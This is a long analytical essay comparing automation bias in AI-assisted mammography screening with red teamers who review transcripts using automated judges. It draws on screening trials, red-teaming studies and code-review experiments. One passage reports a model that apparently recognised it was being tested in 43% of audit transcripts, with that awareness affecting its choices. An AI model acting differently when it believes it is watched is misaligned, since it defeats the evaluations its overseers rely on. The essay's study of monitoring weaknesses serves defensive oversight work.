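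The evidence from working screening readers is less direct. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008), eight readers noted any abnormalities before they looked at the CAD marks. About 3% of the 10,096 cases involved a cancer, including some that surfaced years later. The readers recalled 82% of the cancers with a correct mark and 15% of those without one. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that missing marks had not misled the readers, since they recalled 29 cancers without a correct mark. But this doesn't show how many more cancers they might have recalled without CAD. The gap between 82% and 15% doesn't prove that missing marks caused harm either, because many of the unmarked cancers were probably invisible at the time.

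The radiologists in the study by Watanabe and colleagues also decided before they saw the AI's marks, and they found more cancers after seeing them. But no group saw the marks from the start, so the study cannot show whether the order mattered. Gommers knows of no study that establishes when to show both the overall rating and the marks.

Reading first is still sensible. It leaves a record of what the person thought, so a team can forbid reviewers to withdraw a report just because the tool found nothing. In the Italian test, the researchers' scoring rule kept suspicions that the radiologists later dropped. Danish screening radiologists already have instructions to evaluate a case before considering the AI's marks. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls this order the easiest available protection against anchoring on someone else's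 answer. It might not remove the harm completely, because people may search less carefully in that first read if they know a tool will check their work.

### Do test sets exaggerate the harm?

Experiments on automation bias include far more cancers and AI errors than a reader would see in practice. The AI missed 35% of the cancers in the British set, and 30% of the main suggestions in the Cologne experiment were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns that the Cologne figures cannot be applied directly to practice. The warning is correct about total harm, because readers have few chances to be misled by a tool that rarely misses a cancer.

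The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Let *m* be the share of cancers that the tool misses, *g* the gain in sensitivity on the cancers it catches, and *l* the loss on those it misses. The overall change in sensitivity is

(1 − *m*)*g* − *ml*

and the tool does more good than harm when *m* is below *g* ÷ (*g* + *l*). The 12 Dutch readers gained about 6 percentage points on the cancers that the AI rated as very suspicious, and the British readers lost 32 on those it missed. With these values, the tool helps as long as it misses fewer than about 16% of cancers. If it misses 5%, overall sensitivity rises by about 4 points. If it misses 35%, as in the British set, sensitivity falls by about 7. The two figures come from different tools and readers, so the break-even point is only a rough guide.

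The tool's true miss rate is also hard to know. In the study by Gilbert and colleagues, the software correctly marked 94% of the cancers that screening had found that year but only 17% of those diagnosed later. Many of the later cancers may have been invisible, but the 94% figure leaves out any visible ones that both readers overlooked. A red team would make the same mistake if it tested its automated judge only on failures people had already found.

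Test sets could also understate the harm done by each of the tool's errors. Readers who notice many errors may become wary, but they have little reason to be wary of a tool that has worked well for months. The radiologist Paola Clauser, whose editorial Hall quotes, warns that even experienced readers might overlook a change in the AI's performance after a software update. She recommends testing the AI regularly on local cases. Targets are also much rarer in practice than in a test set, and rarity alone makes people more reluctant to report them. The 2015 American study offers some evidence that CAD can cause misses at real cancer rates, though with older software.

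The experiments therefore provide better evidence that people follow a tool's errors than of how many cancers they miss as a result. Finding out whether a tool helps overall requires trials in screening programmes.

### Reviewing transcripts with an automated judge's labels

A good automated judge will probably help reviewers find more failures in total, but more of the failures they miss will be in transcripts the judge passed. Suppose a batch contains 100 failures and the judge flags 80 of them. The table shows invented results for a reviewer with and without the judge's labels.

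| | Found without labels | Found with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Failures the judge reported (80) | 68 | 76 |
| Failures the judge passed (20) | 12 | 8 |
| All failures (100) | 80 | 84 |

With the labels, the reviewer misses 16 failures instead of 20. But the judge passed 12 of those 16, compared with 8 of the 20 before. If the judge is bad at recognising one kind of harm, the reviewer may now miss most failures of that kind, even while missing fewer failures overall.

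The labels can also make a second reviewer less useful. Suppose two such reviewers work separately and their misses are independent within each row of the table. Without labels, about 5 of the 100 failures get past both reviewers. With labels, about 7 do, even though each reviewer misses fewer individually, because the judge's labels make them more likely to miss the same failures. But by the same calculation, pairs of the 12 Dutch readers would still have missed fewer cancers with AI, because the AI had not given any cancer its lowest rating.

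A red team can check for this with seeded failures, as long as they include some that the judge passes. If the judge catches every seed, the labels will seem to help and the team won't see the harm. The team could show the labels for a random half of the seeds and compare detection with and without them, separately for the failures the judge caught and those it passed.

The effect may be larger for transcripts than for mammograms. When a judge highlights one passage in a long conversation, the reviewer can easily read that passage and skip the rest. If nothing is highlighted, they may skim the whole conversation. But a clear written failure, such as working instructions for a weapon, may be harder to dismiss than a faint shadow on an X-ray. The effect should therefore be greatest for subtle failures, where reviewers have the least evidence of their own to weigh against the judge's label.

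## The machine as a second reader or a sorter of cases

Whether AI helps a screening programme overall depends partly on the role the programme gives it. An AI system can serve as one of the readers, decide how many people read each case, or clear cases that no person reads. Several programmes have tried these arrangements on tens of thousands of women.

| Role of the AI | Who reads each case | When people see the AI's result |
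|---|---|---|
| Second reader | One radiologist and the AI, separately | If either flags the case and it goes to discussion |
| Third reader | Two radiologists and the AI, separately | If any of them flags the case and it goes to discussion |
| Sorter | One radiologist for lower-risk cases, two for the rest | Before or during the reading |
| Sole reader of some cases | The AI alone where it is confident, two radiologists elsewhere | Never, for women the AI clears |

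### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested an AI that sorted examinations and marked suspicious spots. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. In the AI-supported group, the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

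Readers saw the score in their worklist before they opened the case. For scores of 8 to 10, the AI also marked suspicious places, but the software hid these marks until the reader had looked at the images and switched the marks on. Readers were told to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's cases to read.

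The table combines their results with the two-year follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The interval cancer counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
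| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0). Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, and some might never have done so. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it.

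The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although two random groups of this size should have about the same number. Chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. Some of the surplus is probably cancers that ordinary reading would have found at a later screen, or never. If the AI group had found its 76 extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, its measured sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%. The number of interval cancers is therefore a better test of whether the AI group missed fewer dangerous cancers.

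### What non-inferiority means

MASAI's main aim was to show that AI-supported reading was non-inferior to ordinary reading, meaning worse by no more than a margin fixed in advance. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain that they set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, taking the reduction in workload into account.

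The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is below the non-inferiority margin of 1.20, so the trial showed non-inferiority. But the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The 12% reduction that ecancer reports is the point estimate, and the data are consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

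The uncertainty depends on the number of interval cancers far more than on the number of women. To approximate the confidence interval, one can multiply and divide the ratio by

e^(1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93)) ≈ 1.35

If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the upper limit would have been about 1.33, and the trial would have failed to show non-inferiority even with 106,000 women.

### Sorting and marking together

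MASAI cannot show how much of the gain came from sorting and how much from marking, because the AI group had both. Readers in that group also knew each case's score and had the instruction about the top 1%. A trial would need more groups to separate these effects, such as one with sorting but no marks and another with marks but two readers for every case.

Removing the second reader from more than nine in ten cases is unlikely to have increased detection by itself. But sorting also changed how common cancer was in each list. Lång and colleagues give figures for the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

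| AI score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Cancer is no longer rare in the high-risk list. Lång and colleagues deliberately let readers see the scores, hoping the readers would miss fewer cancers in the high-risk list and raise fewer false alarms in the low-risk one. By the same reasoning, a reader who sees thousands of low-risk cases may miss a larger share of the cancers among them, but the low-risk list contains few cancers.

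An AI's marks on the images can probably help radiologists even when it doesn't sort the cases. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each case. AI detection support raised the number of cancers found from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women, with no significant change in the recall rate. The gain was about half as large as MASAI's, but the studies used different programmes and readers, so the difference does not measure the effect of sorting.

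### An independent reader in Stockholm

The ScreenTrustCAD study, reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023), tested AI as a separate reader at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and the AI read the mammograms of 55,581 women, and neither radiologist could see the other's decision or the AI's. If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it and could see the AI's scores and marks. Because nearly every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

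| First readings | Cases discussed | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |
| AI only | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |

One radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. The pairing with AI sent 21% more cases to discussion, but this added only about 1,560 discussions for every 100,000 readings saved. Adding the AI to two radiologists raised detection by 7.6% and discussions by 46%, or about 100 extra discussions for each extra cancer found.

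The AI flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists missed, and it missed 23 that at least one radiologist flagged. Separate first readings preserved this difference, because the radiologists couldn't copy the AI's mistakes without seeing its results.

The recall figures may make the AI look better than it would in practice. When only the AI had flagged a case, the group discussing it knew that two radiologists had found nothing suspicious. Dembrower and colleagues think this made the group more likely to dismiss the case. In a programme with only one radiologist or none at the first stage, the group would have less of this reassurance or none, so it would probably recall more women and might find more cancers. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a later paper by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, reports that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged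 them than if a radiologist had. This may be because the AI's flags were more accurate, or because the group demanded stronger evidence before acting on them.

The study also can't compare interval cancers between the arrangements. All the women had the benefit of both radiologists and the AI, so nobody can observe what would have happened to them under only one of the arrangements.

### Before and after AI in Copenhagen

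The Capital Region of Denmark began using AI to sort cases in routine screening in November 2021. One radiologist reads the low-risk cases, the AI counts as the second reader, and radiologists settle any disagreement. Two radiologists, blinded to each other's decisions, read the remaining cases with AI support. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* compares 60,751 women screened before the change with 58,246 screened after it. The reading workload fell by 33.5%, the share of women recalled fell from 3.09% to 2.46%, and the share found to have cancer rose from 0.70% to 0.82%.

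The comparison was not randomised, and other things changed as well. The median time since a woman's previous screen rose by about 18%, from 845 to 993 days. Cancer detection also rose by about 18%, and the extra time for tumours to grow might explain much of that. In *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region* (2026), Ilse Vejborg, who heads the programme, compares women with similar gaps between screens. Among those with gaps of 2.33 to 2.66 years, detection rose from 0.64% to 0.96%. That supports a real benefit, but most women in the later group had waited longer than this, so those who hadn't may have been unusual. Among those with gaps of 2.66 to 3 years, the rise from 0.66% to 0.77% could be due to chance.

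The fall in recalls may also be partly a return to normal. Vejborg reports a recall rate of 2.5% in the previous screening round, almost the same as the rate with AI.

In situ cancers per woman increased by about 60% and invasive ones by about 11%. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* quotes an editorial's warning that finding more cancers may not reduce interval cancers. The minimum follow-up was 180 days, too short to count most misses. As in MASAI, the AI both sorted cases and supported readers. EMJ reports that Lauritzen's team planned to measure these effects separately.

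### Letting the AI decide alone

A screening programme saves the most work if nobody reads the cases that the AI scores as low risk. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* simulated this with 122,969 Norwegian examinations. Ordinary double reading had found cancer in 0.61% of them. If the programme had left examinations with scores of 1 to 5 unread, it would have found cancer in 0.60% and halved its reading. If it had left all those with scores below 10 unread, it would have found cancer in 0.53%, missing about one in eight of the cancers that radiologists had detected.

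Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a prospective Spanish study of 31,301 women with more favourable results. The AI cleared low-risk cases alone, and two radiologists read the rest with its support. Their workload fell by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. The AI's support in the remaining cases may have more than made up for any cancers missed in the cases no radiologist read.

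In the Danish data, radiologists found cancers even among women whom the AI had rated low-risk. They recalled 215 of these 53,438 women, and 14 had cancer. All 14 cancers were new or had changed since the previous examination, and the radiologists, unlike the AI, could compare the images with earlier ones. Finding each cancer took about 3,800 readings, so a programme might reasonably spend that time elsewhere, or give the AI the earlier images.

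Another approach is to use the AI's decision only when its uncertainty is low. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a scheme developed by Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands. The AI estimates the probability of cancer and the uncertainty of that estimate. If the uncertainty is low, the AI decides whether to recall the woman, and no radiologist reads the case. Otherwise, two radiologists read it as usual.

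Verboom's team tried several measures of uncertainty and chose one based on entropy. For a yes-or-no question with probability *p*, entropy is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

It is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1 and has a maximum of 1 when *p* is 0.5. The team applied it to the average score for the most suspicious region of the image.

The researchers set the thresholds on half of 41,469 old examinations and tested the scheme on the other half. The AI was certain about 38% of cases. For every 1,000 women screened, the scheme would have recalled 23.6 and found 6.6 cancers, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 under double reading. The AI's area under the curve was 0.96 when it was certain and 0.87 when it was not, so the measure did identify cases where the AI was more reliable. But the AI was also certain when it wrongly passed one case in which a radiologist had found an in situ cancer. The scheme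 has only been tested on past cases. In that test, the AI would have made 19% of the recalls with no radiologist involved.

### How a programme can improve while some reading gets worse

These gains do not rule out the harm from wrong prompts described in the previous section.

Suppose double reading finds 750 of 1,000 cancers and the other 250 surface later. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which AI gave its top score to 87–90% of cancers found at screening and 45% of interval cancers. The first two columns of numbers roughly follow those shares, and the last column is invented.

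| AI score | Cancers | Found by double reading | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | 772 | 660 | 710 |
| Lower score | 228 | 90 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 750 | 770 |

The programme finds 20 more cancers, but its readers find a third fewer of the cancers with lower scores. Some of that loss could come from having one reader instead of two, and some from the reader's belief that the case is safe.

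The published MASAI results cannot show whether this happened, because the researchers did not run the AI on images from the ordinary group and so could not compare how often each group found low-scoring cancers. They have kept the images for reanalysis and could make this comparison by scoring those from the ordinary group with the same version of the AI. The AI group found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see, while the ordinary group found 40. This is a small warning sign, but the difference could be due to chance, and an earlier study did not find that AI gives these cancers lower scores.

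Lång and colleagues argue that the AI did not cause harmful automation bias, because false alarms did not increase. Readers did not act on every warning, since they recalled only 38.9% of the women in the top 1% of scores. But the number of false alarms does not measure whether readers wrongly trusted low scores. The interval cancer results make a large overall increase in misses unlikely, but misses could still have increased in one group of cases.

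### Conditions that a red team may lack

Both Swedish trials used a single version of a tested tool throughout. Dembrower and colleagues chose theirs after comparing three products and fixed its threshold before the first woman took part, but the threshold, calibrated on older images to raise detection by 2%, raised it by more. When British researchers ran Google's AI at 12 sites, its scores differed enough from those in earlier tests that the threshold needed recalibration, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. A red team can keep one version of its automated judge throughout an exercise, but its tests of that judge may soon become outdated because new attacks and new models produce transcripts unlike the ones it was tested on.

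The task also stayed the same in these trials, while a red team may be looking for new kinds of harm. An automated judge may rate a transcript with a new kind of harm as safe, with high confidence, because nothing in it resembles the failures the judge was built to detect. If the judge is used to sort cases, that transcript would then get the shortest review.

Above all, red teams lack the later follow-up that let the Swedish researchers count interval cancers. Complaints after a model's release may reveal some missed failures, but only those that users trigger, notice and report.

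To match MASAI's precision, a red team would need about 90 known misses under each of the two arrangements. If 2% of transcripts contained a failure and reviewers missed a fifth of those, the team would need about 22,500 transcripts for each arrangement, and would have to know reliably whether each one contained a failure. Seeding failures would reduce that number, but would measure only misses of the kinds the team had thought to include. A red team could easily measure how much work a sorter saves, but showing that the sorter does not increase misses would be much harder.

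## Red teamers working with automated tools

Researchers have recently observed people attacking AI systems by hand and with automated programs, using AI assistants in a security contest, and checking an AI agent's code. These studies test some of the predictions drawn from radiology more directly than mammography studies can. But most concern devising attacks or checking software, and in none did people work through a queue of stored transcripts.

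### How laboratories combine people and programs

The leading AI companies describe their testing in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI ran internal and external tests for jailbreaks and fixed the weaknesses that turned up. It also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and added new rounds of automated red teaming. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI reports how the model handled difficult requests from real use and human red teaming. An attack that a person devised once can therefore become an automated test for every later model.

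Anthropic's June 2026 system card covers external red teaming, a live bug bounty (a scheme that rewards people for reporting weaknesses), reports from pilot use and an automated behavioural audit. Anthropic's September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 again includes results from the audit. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the method as it stood in April, people write the roughly 1,150 scenarios by hand, and each is used for two sessions on average. An investigator model plays out the scenario with the model under test, and a separate judge model scores the result on roughly 30 kinds of behaviour.

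A model in an automated audit may detect that it is being tested, a problem that mammography does not have. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of this in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. In these transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. cheema objects that the company says little about how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A reviewer could therefore read such a transcript correctly and still learn little about what the model does in ordinary use.

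### Attacks by hand and by program

Users of Crucible, a practice platform built by the company Dreadnode, could type attacks into a chat window or send them from a program, which allows a comparison of the two methods. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts made by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. A digital token proved that an attack had worked, so nobody had to judge a transcript.

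The table shows how often a user eventually solved a challenge. It counts each user once for every challenge they tried.

| Approach | User–challenge pairs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| Automated only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Mixed | 187 | 63.1% |
| Any automation | 347 | 69.5% |

The choice of challenges does not explain the gap. Based on the published success rates for each challenge, the people who worked by hand would have solved about 48% if they had tried the same mix of challenges as those who used programs, which is almost exactly the share they did solve.

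Persistence might explain the gap between automated and manual success rates. Mulla and colleagues give an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual one. The first figure cannot cover all 868 automated sessions, because that would imply about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total in the data. The other published figures allow an average of about 72 attempts per automated session, still nine times the manual average. Overall, about 2% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance, 8 attempts would produce at least one success 15% of the time, and 72 attempts would do so 76% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and people could return for another session, but the difference in the number of attempts could easily produce a gap as large as the one on Crucible.

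The researchers' method of labelling sessions adds to this problem. They first labelled sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual and sessions of more than 1,000 as automated, then trained a classifier that relied most heavily on the number of requests. If someone ran a script a few times and gave up, the session would probably count as a failed manual attempt.

Users also chose their own method, and those who wrote attack programs probably knew more about language models and cared more about solving the challenge than the average visitor. Many of the others may have been casual visitors, since half of all users made 18 attempts or fewer and 41% never solved anything.

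Attempts that mix manual and automated work probably include more cases where a first approach failed. Someone whose first script works has no reason to continue by hand, while someone who starts by hand may write a script only when the challenge proves difficult. The lower success rate of mixed approaches therefore does not show that human involvement makes a program less effective.

All seven researchers worked at Dreadnode, a vendor that may have a commercial interest in showing that automation works. The safest conclusion from their data is that programs let people make many more attempts, and that more attempts find more weaknesses. The study of shopping-assistant auditors is better evidence that tools help, because the auditors' success rate per attempt more than tripled with AI help, and extra attempts alone would not raise that rate. Zhang and colleagues argue that people adapt better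 than automated methods when systems and threats change, but their commentary offers no data.

### Steering a tool or following it

Practitioners can also steer an automated tool as it works. In the *PersonaTeaming* user study, 11 industry practitioners varied test prompts by hand for ten minutes, then spent ten minutes with a tool that offered fixed risk categories and 30 minutes with one that generated prompts from their own descriptions of imagined users. All of them said that the second tool suggested directions they would not have thought of. Several found its suggestions helpful when they were stuck, even if they did not intend to follow them.

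Practitioners who edited the tool's prompts more had more successful attacks (correlation 0.79, confidence interval 0.35 to 0.94). Each edit was also another attempt, so persistence could again explain the correlation. Everyone used the tools in the same order, and by the last session they had practised for 20 minutes. The study therefore can't show that the tool made them more effective, but it does show that suggestions can lead to ideas that neither the person nor the tool started with.

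The study also bears on emotional strain. Some practitioners held back when they wrote in the first person, and one explained that "Writing 'I' felt too close". They were more willing to approach sensitive material through an invented character, which fits the advice actors follow to treat a character as another person. Holding back may make testing less accurate, because a red teamer who does so may leave some harms untested.

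People under time pressure seem to steer AI assistants less than they intend to. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 of the 95 people in a 24-hour university contest with 17 security puzzles. Before the contest, about 60% expected to refine answers together with an AI assistant and 41% expected to reject some of its suggestions. During the contest, the most common approach was to paste in the whole puzzle and ask the assistant to solve it.

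Most contestants had also said that they preferred to understand a command before running it, but in the chat logs they rejected fewer than 1% of the assistant's commands and typically returned with the output 23 seconds after receiving one. The puzzle writer, who reviewed some of the logs, thought that these contestants were merely passing messages between the assistant and the computer. That may be too harsh, because running a command is a quick way to test it, and people can ignore a bad suggestion without telling the assistant. A contestant also soon finds out if the answer is wrong, whereas a transcript reviewer who accepts a wrong label may never find out.

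The contestants delegated more and more to the assistant as the contest went on, but they trusted it less after the contest than before it. The Chinese red teamers who told interviewers that they did not rely on automated tools may also rely on them more than they think, particularly near a deadline.

Tang and colleagues also ran 12 combinations of agent software and language model on the same puzzles with no human help. The best scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost less than $100 to run. Picking the best of 12 afterwards inflates the result, and each agent had up to three attempts at every puzzle. People and agents tended to find different puzzles hard. Agents did especially well at cryptography, while people solved more of the reverse-engineering puzzles, which involve working out how a finished program functions. A person and an agent working separately might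 therefore solve more puzzles between them than two people or two agents would.

### One brief, the same blind spots

A person and a tool can lose this advantage if they work from the same instructions. Feffer and colleagues simulated red teams to see how much instructions matter. They took five briefs from real exercises with human red teamers. A language model rewrote each brief for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The same model generated 100 attacks from each version. Across five target models, this came to 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable responses. A different model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

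| Feature of the brief | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Names a broad harm | 18.3% |
| Names a narrower type of harm | 16.1% |
| Names one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| Includes examples | 21.7% |
| No examples | 14.4% |
| Defines harm | 15.1% |
| Does not define harm | 18.7% |

Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied only the kind of harm and the level of detail. Whether a version had examples or definitions depended on which of the five original briefs it came from. The comparison between briefs with and without examples is therefore based on only five documents, however many attacks the researchers ran, and those documents also differed in other ways.

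The results for the kind of harm are more reliable. Switching from one kind to another typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for switching target models. So the topic of a brief matters nearly as much as the choice of model. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise cannot show that a model is free of harms left out of its brief.

An invented example shows why sharing a brief matters. Suppose a model has 100 weaknesses, and brief 1 covers half of them and brief 2 the other half. With either brief, a person or a tool finds 80% of the weaknesses it covers and 20% of the rest, which makes 50 in total.

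| Weaknesses | Both miss, same brief | Both miss, different briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by brief 1 (50) | 2 | 8 |
| Covered by brief 2 (50) | 32 | 8 |
| All (100) | 34 | 16 |

When both work from brief 1, they miss 34 weaknesses, more than twice as many as when they work from different briefs. They are procedurally independent in both cases, so the gap comes entirely from the covariance of their misses.

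The real overlap between a person and a tool may be smaller, because people can depart from their instructions. Feffer and colleagues simulated every attacker, so their results do not measure how closely human red teamers follow a brief. Two automated attackers with the same brief and the same model probably overlap more than a person and a tool.

### Errors in automated judges

The judge that scores the attacks adds errors of its own, and an attack success rate depends on them. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies. If *p* is the true success rate, the judge reports

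0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)

In the simulation by Feffer and colleagues, the judge labeled about 17% of attacks as successful. With these invented error rates, the true figure would be about 14%, and a quarter of the reported successes would be false alarms.

If the judge made such errors equally often with both briefs, they would shrink any difference between the briefs, not create one, so a measured gap of 7.3 percentage points between briefs with and without examples would mean a true gap of about 8.6. But a judge may be worse at recognising some kinds of failure than others. If one brief produces more replies that confuse the judge, part of the measured gap comes from the judge and not from the attacks. Feffer and colleagues used a single judge for all their main results and list this as a limitation.

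Mulla and colleagues asked two models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, to judge which Crucible sessions involved a program. Claude 3.7 identified 580 sessions and GPT-4o identified 881. Even if GPT-4o's list included every session on Claude 3.7's, they disagreed about 301 sessions, about a third of the longer list. Without a reliable answer for most sessions, nobody can tell which model was more accurate. Deciding whether a session involved a program is also a different task from deciding whether a reply is harmful, so the figure is only a warning that judges can differ widely.

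These two judges came from different companies. Judges built on the same or closely related models might agree more often only because they make the same mistakes, which would make their agreement weak evidence that either was right. Neither Mulla and colleagues nor Feffer and colleagues measured this. The technical tests in *PersonaTeaming* used GPT-4o both to rewrite the prompts and to judge the replies, and GPT-4o was also one of the six models under attack. If GPT-4o fails to detect a certain kind of harm, it might also fail to write prompts that provoke that harm.

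A team can test whether two automated judges make the same errors by running both on known failures, as it would with two human reviewers. Those failures should come from human reviewers or objective checks, because another copy of the judge would miss the same ones.

### Checking an AI agent's work

A study of programmers comes closest to the situation of a red teamer who checks what a tool has already passed. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks did not detect. The researchers had warned all the participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

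The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so a supervisor could not have used it to choose which work to recheck. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were slightly more informative, averaging 4.1 for the defects they fixed and 3.5 for those they missed.

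Few of the misses came from doing nothing. The table follows the 71 tasks through the stages of a successful check.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Had a silent defect | 71 |
| The programmer did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| The extra checks addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The checks produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The programmer recognised the defect | 30 |
| The programmer fixed it | 26 |

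Programmers fixed two more defects without going through all these stages. The largest loss came from checks that were too general, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own work. In five cases, people had evidence of the defect in front of them but did not realise what it meant. Radiologists similarly miss some tumours because they never look at them, and others because they examine them and dismiss them.

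Four of the six tasks contained a defect, so rarity within the experiment can't explain these misses. The passing checks may have reassured people, as the absence of a prompt seems to reassure mammogram readers. One participant said they had assumed the code was correct once the checks passed. But every task came with the same kind of checks, so the study can't show how many silent defects people would have found without them.

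Programming experience helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people respectively. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, but they must have spent some of the extra time on repairs, so the figures do not prove that slower checking finds more defects.

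Programmers fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) when it came immediately after an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful and that a single success can undo the effect. This would resemble the short-lived benefit of a burst of common targets.

This evidence is weak, as Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge. Only six people were in the group with a correct task in between, and the silent defects varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The gap remained after adjusting for difficulty, but the pattern is odd. Programmers who had not yet met the obvious failure in that round fixed 39% of the silent defects, so if the failure's effect had merely worn off, the rate should have returned to about that level instead of falling to 9%. The published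 totals also imply 14 successes after an obvious failure, but the two groups' successes add up to 13. If the missing success belonged to the smaller group, that group's rate would double to 18%.

Over months of such work, people might become worse at checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using AI agents wears down the abilities people need to supervise them. An agent that keeps asking for permission teaches people to approve without reading. Agents also often present an answer before people have formed their own, which makes people more likely to agree. Because agents do the routine work, people get less practice and are least prepared when an agent fails. The paper adds that training later models on careless approvals could spread the harm to those models.

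The position paper draws much of its evidence from other kinds of automation. The programmers who often delegated work to agents caught as many defects as those who rarely did, so there is no sign of lost skill. But the comparison cannot rule out a decline, because it covers different people at one moment, and those who delegated most may have started with more skill.

### Which predictions have support

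Two predictions from radiology have some direct support. The first is that people overlook errors in work that has passed an automatic check, as the programmers did. The second is that people who plan to question a tool's suggestions often follow them, as the contestants did. Neither study involved judging harmful transcripts or compared people who had the tool with people who did not.

To measure how much a judge's label influences a reviewer, researchers would have to randomly assign people to review the same transcripts with or without the label. Crucible, the contest, the practitioner study and the programming experiment all lack this comparison, so they cannot show whether labels cause reviewers to miss failures they would have found alone, or how much labels help when the judge is right. Evidence from mammography suggests that both effects occur, but it gives no reliable estimate of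 their size for text.

The evidence partly supports the idea that people and tools working from the same brief will miss the same weaknesses. Feffer and colleagues showed that instructions change how often simulated attacks succeed, but they did not measure how much the weaknesses found by people overlap with those found by tools.

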